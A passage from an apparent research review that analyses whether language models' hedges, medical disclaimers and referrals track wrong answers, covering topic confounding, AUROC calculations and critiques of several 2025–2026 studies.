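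Now let *pₜ* be topic *t*'s share of all answers, *hₜ* its hedging rate, *eₜ* its error rate and *cₜ* the covariance within it. From the definition of covariance, the share of the topic's answers that are both hedged and wrong is *cₜ* + *hₜeₜ*. Averaging this over the topics gives the share for the whole dataset, Σ*pₜcₜ* + Σ*pₜhₜeₜ*. Subtracting the product of the overall hedging rate *h* and the overall error rate *e* leaves:

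Cov(*H*, *E*) = Σ*pₜcₜ* + (Σ*pₜhₜeₜ* − *he*)

The first term is the average covariance within topics, which comes from error tracking. The term in brackets is the covariance between the topics' hedging rates and their error rates. It is positive if the model hedges more on topics where it makes more mistakes.

In the example with medical and everyday questions, 24% of the medical answers are both hedged and wrong. This equals the hedging rate times the error rate (0.60 × 0.40), so the covariance within medicine is zero. It is also zero for everyday questions, where 1% of answers are both hedged and wrong (0.10 × 0.10). The average of 0.24 and 0.01 is 0.125, while the overall hedging rate times the overall error rate is 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875. The overall covariance is therefore 0.0375, and all of it comes from differences between the topics.

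Dividing a covariance by *e*(1 − *e*) converts it back to a gap between hedging rates. Here, 0.0375 divided by 0.25 × 0.75 is 0.20, the pooled gap of 20 points, which gives the AUROC of 0.60.

For medicine and trivia, the part within topics is 0.034 and the part between topics is −0.047. They add up to −0.013, which corresponds to a gap of about −6 points.

The between-topic part depends on which questions the researchers chose. If they doubled the number of medical questions, the pooled AUROC would change even though the model behaved the same. The between-topic part disappears if every topic has the same error rate, and for a yes/no hedge the pooled gap then equals the average gap within topics. That equality fails for graded scores such as percentages. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez show that when scores shift from group to group, pooling can make a graded test look weaker even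 if every group has the same disease rate.

### What a hedge adds once the topic is known

A hedge carries information beyond the topic if it still predicts error among answers on the same topic. In symbols, P(wrong | hedged, topic) must be greater than P(wrong | topic), which is equivalent to *w* being greater than *r* within the topic.

It helps to compare the hedges with a baseline that uses only the topic. For the medical and everyday questions, distrusting every medical answer and trusting every everyday one gives an AUROC of 0.70. The hedges alone give 0.60, and combining them with the topic does not improve on 0.70. For the medical and trivia questions, the topic alone gives 0.74, and the topic and hedges together give 0.78. The hedges add information in this case, even though their own pooled AUROC is below 0.5.

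Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, apply similar reasoning to programs that predict a model's errors from its internal state. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B's answers in many subject areas were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A program could then predict errors just by recognizing the subject, a strategy they call a domain shortcut. To correct for this, they estimate how well information about the question alone predicts errors and subtract that from the program's performance. They also warn about question format, because a guess is right half the time on a two-option question but almost never on an open one.

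Whether a hedge passes the test can depend on how broadly researchers define a topic. "Medicine" includes both anatomy and drug doses. If a model makes more errors on doses, and hedges every dose question but no anatomy question, its hedges will track error within medicine but not within either subtopic. Broad categories can also be arbitrary. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) grouped 56 exam subjects into six domains and used AUROC to measure how well 33 models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers. Across the models, the AUROCs of two subjects in the same domain were no more strongly correlated than those of subjects in different domains.

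### Why a random intercept for each question is not enough

The narrowest possible topic is a single question, and some studies use a statistical model that seems to compare answers to the same question. Sadi and colleagues had five models answer the same questions, then fitted a regression in which the log-odds of a hedge depend on whether the answer is wrong, plus an adjustment (a random intercept) for each question and each model. The question intercepts allow for differences in how often questions attract hedges, whichever model answers.

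However, the regression assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to whether the answers are wrong. That assumption is false if answers to medical questions are both hedged more and wrong more often, a problem known as confounding by cluster. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* explains that the estimated effect is then biased. The estimate mixes comparisons within a question with comparisons between questions, and the latter reintroduce the effect of topic. With one answer per question, the estimate rests entirely on comparisons between questions. Five answers per question reduce the problem but don't remove it.

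The usual remedy is to add each cluster's average as another predictor, which here is the share of models that got the question wrong. The coefficient for a wrong answer then reflects whether models that missed a question hedged more than models that got it right. Researchers can instead give every question its own fixed term, which avoids the bias but makes the estimates less precise, according to *Random-Effects, Fixed-Effects and the within-between Specification for Clustered Data*. Either way, questions that all the models get right, or all get wrong, contribute nothing to the comparison.

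Comparing answers only within single questions is also stricter than error tracking requires. A model that hedges more on hard medical questions than on easy ones gives readers useful information, but this comparison discards it. It is better to separate error tracking from topic tracking with a fixed term for each topic and a term that lets the effect of being wrong differ between topics.

Readers also can't tell how much confounding a regression has corrected by comparing its odds ratio with the pooled one. In Sadi and colleagues' study, removing a key detail from a question multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.69 in the pooled data and by 4.12 in the regression with random intercepts. They attribute the difference to how much the questions varied in difficulty. A question one standard deviation harder than average had about 16 times the odds of a wrong answer, and with variation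 that large, the two kinds of odds ratio differ even without confounding.

### A study that could separate them

To tell error tracking from topic tracking, a study needs many questions in each topic and, above all, many wrong answers. Cacioli used 250 questions per domain, but the models were so accurate that the typical domain yielded only 20 errors per model. Suppose a model hedges 40% of 20 wrong answers and 20% of 230 right ones. The AUROC is 0.60, with a 95% margin of about 0.11 either way, so the result is compatible with no error tracking. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, the margin shrinks to about 0.04. As models become more accurate, researchers will need harder questions or many more of them.

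Cacioli's results show why separate figures for each domain matter and how easily they can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had an overall AUROC of 0.71, with 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science. That difference was too large to be explained by sampling error, but for most models the pattern across domains was mostly noise. When Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves, the median correlation between a model's six domain values in one half and those in the other was only 0.16.

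The questions should also be of the same kind across topics. Sadi and colleagues compared general with specialist knowledge, but many of their specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to trick models into repeating common misconceptions. The models missed 18% of the general questions from a trivia collection and 64% of those from a geography exam, largely because some exam questions referred to answer options that the prompt left out. A difference in hedging between topics built this way could come from the source of the questions as easily as from their subject.

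Several models should answer every question, so that researchers can tell whether hedges depend on the question, regardless of which model answers it, or on whether the particular answer is wrong. Comparing models also helps explain why one scores better than another. Cacioli found that the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.57 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 in Gemma 4 31B, both open Google models. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On those it still missed, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower. Most of the gain came from making fewer confident mistakes, and little came from lower confidence in the mistakes that remained.

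Finally, the study should report the number of wrong and right answers for every topic and model, and how many of each were hedged. Readers can calculate every statistic in this section from those four counts, except ECE, which also needs a confidence value for each kind of wording. If a study needs a single summary, Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez recommend one that, applied to hedges, is the average of the topics' AUROCs, weighted by each topic's number of wrong answers. It correctly gives 0.50 for the medical and everyday questions and 0.60 for medicine and trivia. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) advises using such an average when a test is about equally accurate in every group, and giving priority to the separate results when its accuracy varies.

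## Unprompted hedges on right and wrong answers

Sadi and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether unprompted hedges appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Before scoring any replies, they registered the prediction that "when a model is wrong it still sounds sure of itself". At the end of May 2026, they queried gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. All five are open-weight and well behind the best models of December 2026.

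Apart from requests for clarification and refusals, the models gave 1,169 answers to the 142 questions, each asked in full and with a key detail removed. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. In a regression that adjusted for the question and the model, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93). Hedges gave some information about error, but most wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56.

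A reader who checked only the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers picked at random. They would miss the other 390 errors.

Sadi and colleagues count these results as support for their prediction. But the prediction was loose, because it set no threshold for how many errors had to be stated confidently. A model that hedged 40% of its errors and none of its right answers would also have fit the prediction, even though every hedge would mark an error.

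Strengthening words such as "definitely" didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they appeared in only 2.1% of wrong answers. Splitting answers only into hedged and unhedged gives an AUROC of 0.57, based on the counts above. Sadi and colleagues got a slightly lower 0.56 when they treated assertive wording as a third level. Assertive wording seems to have been a little more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

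Of the five models, Nemotron hedged the smallest share of its wrong answers (17.5%), while Gemma 3 hedged 19.1% and Gemma 4 hedged 39.2%. Those rates cap the AUROC of a yes/no hedge at about 0.59 for Nemotron and 0.70 for Gemma 4. Sadi and colleagues don't give each model's hedging rate on right answers, so Gemma 4 may have hedged more selectively than the others or just more often.

### When the question lacks a detail

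Removing a detail from a question makes an error more likely without changing the topic. Hedges should therefore become more common if they track likely error, but not if they track only the topic.

| | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers hedged | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers hedged | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| All answers hedged | 13.8% | 22.1% |

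The last row follows from the others. Sadi and colleagues focus on the wrong answers, where the rise from 22.3% to 27.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They conclude that hedging did not track the added risk.

That seems a little harsh. A model that answers "Apache" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" has guessed that the question is about Geronimo. That guess should be hedged even if it matches the answer key, so the hedging rate on all answers is a fairer measure of whether the models responded to the missing detail. That rate rose by more than the extra errors can explain. If the models had kept hedging right and wrong answers at their original rates, the overall rate would have reached only about 15.6%.

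Still, the models gave 78% of these answers without a hedge, and the added hedges were not concentrated on the errors, so they were little help in telling which guesses were wrong. The likelihood ratio of a hedge fell from 2.7 on full questions to 1.7 on incomplete ones, though that drop could be due to chance.

The models reacted to a missing detail mainly by asking for it. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They asked, declined or hedged on about 48% of incomplete questions and 15% of full ones. The hedging rates in the table therefore cover only questions that a model answered, possibly because the remaining wording seemed clear enough. The models named the person or thing they had assumed, or pointed out that context was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%).

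*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found much higher rates of that kind of warning. Among wrong answers to unanswerable questions, the share that mentioned the underlying problem ranged from 42.2% for Phi, a Microsoft model, to 69.7% for Claude. A question with no answer may be easier to recognize than one that lacks a name, and Sadi and colleagues searched for set phrases, which could miss some warnings. Neither figure shows whether such warnings are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

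### How much of the signal could come from the topic

The models in Sadi and colleagues' study got 57.4% of specialist answers wrong and 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points in every model. If the models also hedged more on specialist questions, some of the link between hedges and errors would come from the topic. The study doesn't report hedging by domain, but its other figures limit how much of the link the topic could explain.

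The error rates imply about 654 general answers and 515 specialist ones. The most extreme assumption is that all 200 hedges fell at random among the specialist answers. The models would then have hedged about 22% of all wrong answers and 13% of all right ones, a gap of 9 points, which is well short of the 14 points in the data. If the models hedged specialist answers twice as often as general ones, the gap would be less than 3 points. The split between general and specialist questions therefore can't account for the whole 14-point gap, and probably accounts for little of it.

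Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the prompt did not include. By subtraction, the models got 86 of their 91 answers to these questions wrong, and any hedges in those answers might be a reaction to the missing options. If the models hedged half of the 86 wrong answers, their hedging rate on the remaining errors would be about 20%, compared with 24.7% on all errors. Sadi and colleagues repeated their analysis of error rates without the 14 questions but do not report the same check for hedging.

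The counts in the first table give a pooled odds ratio of 2.6 (128 × 579 divided by 390 × 72), close to the 2.45 obtained after adjusting for the question. If the models had hedged certain questions regardless of whether they got them right, the adjustment should have moved the odds ratio towards 1. The ratio hardly changed, which suggests that the hedges track error to some extent and not only the topic.

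This evidence is weaker than it looks. Random intercepts remove only part of the confounding between questions, and the adjusted and pooled odds ratios would normally differ even without confounding. Suppose the log-odds of a hedge vary across questions with a standard deviation of 1.5. An adjusted odds ratio of 2.45 would then correspond to a pooled one of only about 2.0, provided the questions that get more hedges are no harder than the rest. A pooled value of 2.6 would mean that they are harder, and that part of the signal comes from differences between questions. Sadi and colleagues do not report this standard deviation for hedging, and knowing it would still not show whether the models were reacting to a subject such as medicine or to the harder questions within it.

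The released data include every reply with its labels and a key to the models. Other researchers could use them to count hedges on right and wrong answers for each source of questions, drop the 14 defective questions, and add to the regression the share of models that missed each question. The results would be imprecise, because 200 hedges across five models and five sources average eight per combination. Only 28 questions test clinical knowledge, and only two test law.

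### MRI questions

Radau found that hedging language did not predict wrong answers in the free-text version of MRI-Eval. The AUROC was about 0.50, or chance level, for every model. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 1,365 answers, for a total of 5,460.

The models' accuracy varied widely across the nine categories of question. The three proprietary models correctly answered 92.5% to 95.5% of questions on how tissue properties produce contrast in an image, but only 26% to 30% of those on operating scanners made by General Electric (GE). Llama answered 13.8% of the GE questions correctly.

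With differences this large, even hedges that tracked only the topic could have raised the AUROC. Two of the categories cover GE's products, and they contain 70% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and 22% of its right ones. If GPT-5.4 had hedged a random 20% of its answers about GE and a random 5% of the rest, its AUROC would have been 0.54. A value of about 0.50 suggests that the models were no more likely to hedge when they were wrong, or on the subjects they knew least about.

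The models' hedges may still track topic in other ways. GPT-5.4 was right on 69% of questions about MRI safety, close to its overall 60%. If it had hedged half of its safety answers and nothing else, the AUROC would have been 0.49, which also rounds to "about 0.50". This analysis could therefore miss models that are cautious about dangerous subjects regardless of how well they know them.

The larger problem is that Radau doesn't report how many answers contained a hedge. If hedges are rare, the AUROC stays near 0.50 however well a model places them. Radau concludes that the answers "sounded equally confident" whether right or wrong. It makes no practical difference to a reader whether the models misplaced their hedges or hardly used any.

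One might expect few hedges because the questions came from textbooks, manuals and course materials, and most asked for a single fact. The questions about GE also named the scanner, which removed one source of doubt.

The method is also hard to assess because the analysis takes up one paragraph of an appendix. Radau gives "maybe" and "possibly" as examples of hedges, but no full list or coding rule. A search that missed many hedges would also push the AUROC towards 0.50.

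Grok's marking is a smaller concern. It was occasionally strict, which could have weakened a link between hedging and error but not removed it. A bias against hedged answers would have pushed the AUROC above 0.50.

The sample was also large enough. If GPT-5.4 had hedged about 10% of its answers, the 95% margin of error on its AUROC would have been less than 0.02, so a value like the 0.56 in Sadi and colleagues' study would have been clearly distinguishable from chance (0.5). Radau's result is good evidence that these answers gave readers no useful warning, but much weaker evidence about whether the hedges were badly placed or too few.

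### Invented drugs, appliances and citations

Some errors are easy to identify when a question is about something that does not exist, because any reply that treats it as real is wrong. *What's in a Name?* asked models whether made-up drugs worked for particular conditions. Some names, such as "dimicillin", joined an invented stem to a real drug ending, and others, such as "dimiglimto", were entirely invented.

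The researchers then had a model label each reply that treated the drug as real. A reply counted as uncertain if it hedged, suggested a misspelling, or admitted limited knowledge. The table gives the share of uncertain replies.

| Model | Invented stem, real ending | Entirely invented name | Real drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Meditron3-7B | 33.6% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
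| OLMo 3 7B | 27.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

OLMo was the only model that expressed more doubt about nonexistent drugs than about real ones, and it did so only when the names were entirely invented. If all the replies about real drugs were right, the AUROCs would range from 0.44 to 0.53.

Not all of them were right, however. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels. The researchers didn't mark these replies for accuracy, so errors about real drugs may hide some of the difference. The table also leaves out replies that recognized a name as invented, so it covers only cases where the model was fooled. These models are also weak by the standards of December 2026. Meditron3, a medical model, and OLMo are small, and Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Flash.

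In orthodontics, models hedged much more often when a question contained something invented. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with no instructions beyond the question. Forty-five of the questions included a fabricated element, such as a nonexistent bracket system. A program searched the replies for 36 hedging patterns and found hedges in 50 of the 225 replies to questions with a fabricated element (22%) and in 7 of the 275 replies to the others (2.5%).

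All of these questions are about orthodontics, so the difference can't come from caution about the specialty. But the difference doesn't show that the models hedged their errors. If someone asks about a bracket system that doesn't exist, "I'm not aware of a system by that name" may be the best reply, and it could well count as a hedge. The drug study left out replies that questioned whether the drug was real, which may also be why it found so little.

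Allaf and Ozcan could not directly test the link between hedging and error because they counted a reply as a fabricated protocol only if it had at least 500 characters and no hedge. One of the 50 hedged replies and 59 of the 175 unhedged ones contained an error serious enough to affect treatment, but most of that difference comes from the definition. Allaf and Ozcan point this out and do not treat the difference as a finding.

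Allaf and Ozcan turned instead to wrong numbers, such as an incorrect force value, because the definition of those errors did not mention hedging. They found seven, one among the study's 57 hedged replies (1.8%) and six among the 443 unhedged ones (1.4%). They concluded from this that hedging does not predict clinically serious errors. Seven errors are too few to show that, since the data would look much the same if hedges were moderately informative.

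The models also differed in how often they hedged on the questions with fabricated elements, from 42.2% of replies for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.9% for Llama 3.3. An average over several models may therefore not be close to any single model's rate.

There seems to be little comparable work on unprompted hedges in law or finance. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models about Saudi and European data protection law, but it measured the confidence they reported as a number. The models reported an average confidence of 0.91 for fabricated citations, slightly below the 0.95 for correct responses. These scores don't show whether the models worded the answers with fabricated citations more cautiously.

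### Stronger signals

Some hedges separate right from wrong answers better than those in Sadi and colleagues' study. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined systems that combine a model's own knowledge with information from a document. Each answer included a claim from the model's knowledge, framed as "as far as I know", and the researchers grouped these claims by the epistemic marker the model used.

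| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: correct | Llama: claims | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| No marker | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily down the table for both models. If the rows are treated as a ranking from most to least sure, the counts imply an AUROC of 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. Much of this comes from strengthening markers. Comparing only the hedged answers in the bottom two rows with all the others gives 0.55 and 0.60, so Qwen's hedges were about as informative as those of Sadi and colleagues' models. The format separates out the model's own knowledge, which may encourage it to comment on how sure it is, so the same models might use fewer markers in ordinary replies. The results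 are not split by topic.

A much stronger signal comes from the reasoning a model writes alongside its answer. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic agent on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model. The agent questioned a simulated patient, looked up test results and made a diagnosis, five times for each of 551 hospital cases. It got 499 cases right and 52 wrong. A score based on how heavily the agent hedged in its reasoning distinguished the right cases from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The same score was less informative when computed from the short final diagnosis.

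A model has more room to express doubt in its reasoning than in a one-line diagnosis. The score also had an advantage over a single yes/no hedge, because it could take many values and drew on five attempts per case. The cases covered seven diseases, and accuracy was lowest for pneumonia, so differences between diseases may explain part of the result. On a harder set of cases from published reports, hedging predicted errors less well.

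Zhang and colleagues also raised the risk of error on the same cases, much as Sadi and colleagues did by removing details. They withheld the patient's initial history, so the simulated patient could make things up, and the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The hedging score still ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as before. But the reasoning sounded only slightly less certain overall, and in pneumonia cases it sounded more certain even though accuracy had dropped. A hospital that had set a cutoff using the original cases would probably have accepted many more wrong diagnoses.

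## Medical disclaimers and caution by topic, urgency and asker

Most studies of caution in medical answers count disclaimers and referrals, not hedges, and few also check whether the answers are correct. They can show what makes a model cautious, such as the subject, the urgency of the case or the person asking. With one small exception, the studies below can't show whether models are more cautious when their answers are wrong.

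### The decline in disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 17 language models 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines, with 100 each on emergencies, medication safety, mental health, test results, and symptoms and treatment. They also gave the models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They submitted each question and image three times per model between February and April 2025.

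A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "Consult your doctor" did not count.

Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The decline is real but less smooth than these averages make it look. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. If the nine count equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most models had nearly stopped using disclaimers by then.

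For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, added disclaimers to 68.8% of its replies about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. An unweighted average of the four models from 2025 is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 20%, close to the published figure.

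Newer studies disagree about how far disclaimers have disappeared. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, many versions of 60 low-risk health questions. They scored defensive disclaimers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and every model averaged 1.001 or 1.002. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the answers had little need for disclaimers.

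In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions. About 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer, with no clear pattern by model generation. Models therefore seem to have kept using disclaimers in at least one subject.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain from ten models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted phrases such as "please consult a professional doctor", which Sharma and colleagues did not count.

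### Disclaimers depend on the subject

The clearest difference between subjects comes from the oldest model that Sharma and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Category of question | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% |
| Test results | 9.6% |
| Medication safety | 0.3% |

Errors alone can't explain a range this wide. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo had added disclaimers to wrong answers at one fixed rate and to right answers at a lower fixed rate in every category. To reach both 80.7% and 0.3%, it would have had to get at least 80% of the mental health questions wrong and fewer than 1 in 200 of the medication questions wrong. That isn't plausible, so the disclaimers must have depended on the subject in some way. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers' policies may single out emotionally sensitive subjects.

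The disclaimers could still have tracked error within a category. For example, the one in five mental health answers without a disclaimer may have been more reliable than the rest. Sharma and colleagues didn't grade the answers to the 500 questions for correctness, so their study can't test this. They leave the link between disclaimers and uncertainty to future work.

Even the topic "medication" is too broad to predict how cautious a model will be. In Flathers and colleagues' data, disclaimers were more common on medication questions (21%) than overall. Those questions asked which psychiatric drugs the model would recommend for someone, whereas many of the medication questions GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in the other study were about side effects and interactions. The two studies also tested different models and defined disclaimers differently.

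For the images, Sharma and colleagues did measure accuracy, which had a correlation of −0.64 with the disclaimer rate. The correlation compares whole models, not answers, so it doesn't show whether a model adds disclaimers to the answers more likely to be wrong. (Its p-value fits about 15 data points, or roughly one per model.) Newer models tended to be more accurate and to use fewer disclaimers. A developer that improved a model's accuracy and removed its disclaimers in the same release would contribute to this correlation, even if each model added disclaimers to answers at random.

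Models also added disclaimers more often to images that showed something dangerous, such as pneumonia or a malignant skin lesion. GPT-4 Turbo added them to 34% of all mammograms but 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to severity. To find out whether error mattered too, someone would have to compare mammograms that a model read correctly with others in the same category that it misread.

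In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study, the models included disclaimers least often where they performed worst. Only 28% of answers about spinal scans had a disclaimer, compared with 82.8% of the text answers. The models averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4 on the three cases that tested scan reading alone, while 88% of the recommendations in their text answers were accurate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in all 25 of its text answers and in none of its five answers about scans. If disclaimers had followed the error rate from task to task, they would have been more common in the answers about scans. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only five image cases and the researchers chose them to be difficult.

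Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, measured how often the chatbots' answers included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye problems and entered each five times into the free versions of both chatbots, now well out of date. They judged 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's to be potentially harmful. Across the ten problems, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share judged potentially harmful, and for ChatGPT-4o the correlation was negative.

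That analysis compares one eye problem with another, but DeepSeek's results also allow a comparison within each problem. For nine of the ten, DeepSeek added a disclaimer either to all five answers or to none. Four of them show every combination:

| Problem | DeepSeek answers with a disclaimer | DeepSeek answers that were potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Scratched cornea | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dry eye | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
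| Sudden double vision | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stye | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A disclaimer that appears on every answer to a question, or on none, can't separate the harmful answers to that question from the rest. Calculated from the published counts for all 50 answers, DeepSeek's disclaimer rate was between 53% and 58% for harmful answers and between 58% and 61% for the others. These are ranges because the counts for one question don't show how many of the harmful answers had disclaimers. The study is small, and harm is not the same as error, but the result is what one would expect if the question alone decides whether a disclaimer appears.

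### Referrals become stronger with urgency

Unlike a standard disclaimer, a referral can be tailored to the case, for instance by telling the patient how soon to seek care. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested whether models do this. From 1,000 messages that patients had sent to online doctors, they kept 227 that described undiagnosed symptoms and could be understood without an image or test result. A doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of each message separately, then settled their disagreements. They rated 77 cases as low urgency, meaning online advice was enough at first, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high.

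In July 2025, the researchers sent every message to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, all since superseded. They rated the 908 replies on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Strongest caution in the reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A general disclaimer |
| 3 | See a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse |
| 4 | See a doctor |
| 5 | See a doctor urgently |

GPT-4o rated the replies, and two doctors also rated 240 of them. GPT-4o's agreement with the doctors, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.71 depending on which model had written the reply. The doctors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.58 to 0.76.

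All four models gave stronger referrals in more urgent cases. In the published counts, they told patients to seek care urgently in 15 of 308 replies to low-urgency cases (5%) and 198 of 600 replies to the other cases (33%). Only 4 of 160 replies to high-urgency cases lacked a clear instruction to see a doctor. Unlike DeepSeek's disclaimers about eye problems, these referrals varied with the case in a way that makes medical sense.

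About 97% of the replies suggested seeing a doctor in some form, and GPT-4o, Claude and Grok usually made an explicit referral even in low-urgency cases. Advice this common can hardly distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Even if 80% of the replies were right, and those included every reply that didn't suggest a doctor, using the suggestion to predict errors would give an AUROC of only about 0.52.

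The strength of the referral might be more informative than its presence, but Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was accurate. It isn't obvious whether stronger referrals would accompany more errors or fewer, since some emergencies are easy to recognize, while a vague complaint that has lasted for months can be hard to diagnose. The scale also can't show whether disclaimers became more common with urgency, because it records only the strongest form of caution in each reply.

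### A safety score that includes hedging

*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) appears at first to offer more direct evidence that hedging accompanies good answers. Three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 300 questions of the kind that worried parents ask. The number of hedging phrases in an answer had a correlation of 0.68 with its safety score. All three models were old by December 2026.

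The trouble is how a program calculated the safety score, which runs from 0 to 15:

| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| No definite diagnosis | 3 |
| Referral to a professional | 5 |
| Hedging phrases, one point each | 3 |
| Words that signal urgency | 2 |
| No drug doses or treatment instructions | 2 |

Hedging raises the score by definition, so some correlation was certain. Answers with two or more hedging phrases averaged 12.1 points, and the others averaged 9.8. The phrases add two or three points to answers in the first group. They add at most one point in the second group, and usually none, because the average answer contained 0.04 to 0.22 such phrases, depending on the model. The scoring rule therefore accounts for most of the 2.3-point gap.

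The categories also overlap. Zolfaghari's examples of hedging phrases are "I am not a doctor", "cannot diagnose" and "should consult". The first two are disclaimers. The third is a referral, and its "consult" also earns the five points for referring the parent to a professional. The prompt included an instruction to use real hedges such as "might indicate" and "possibly", but the examples of phrases that earn points don't include them.

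The score doesn't measure whether the medical information was right. The program may also be faulty, since it found no sign of urgency in any answer, even though it searched for words including "immediately" and "urgent" and the prompt told the models to send emergencies to hospital. The correlation of 0.68 mainly shows that answers with more cautious phrases score higher on a test that rewards them.

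### Who is asking, and how

Caution also changes when the facts of the question stay the same. Besides comparing hedges with errors, Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia. They asked each question four times: with no introduction, as a patient, as a physician and as a pharmacology researcher.

| Stated asker | Answers with a safety caveat |
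|---|---|
| None | 90.8% |
| Patient | 99.2% |
| Physician | 94.4% |
| Researcher | 89.6% |

Sadi and colleagues predicted that experts would get fewer caveats, but neither expert's caveat rate differed from the anonymous rate by more than chance could explain. The patient's rate was the highest in all five models. However, the patient's introduction was "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even before questions about ladders or grease fires. A model may add a caveat because of the prescription, so Sadi and colleagues do not attribute the increase to being a patient.

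Flathers and colleagues found larger differences when they rewrote the whole message. They described each of 19 cases, most of them psychiatric conditions, from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. The models advised professional help in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and included disclaimers in 14%. For clinicians, the figures were 66% and 6%.

Some of this is sensible, since a psychiatrist asking about a patient is already a professional. The messages also differed in more than who sent them, since the clinician's used medical chart shorthand and named the diagnosis, while the patient's was casual and misspelled. Flathers and colleagues set no correct answers because experts disagree about many of the treatments, so their results can't show whether the people who received more caution also received worse advice.

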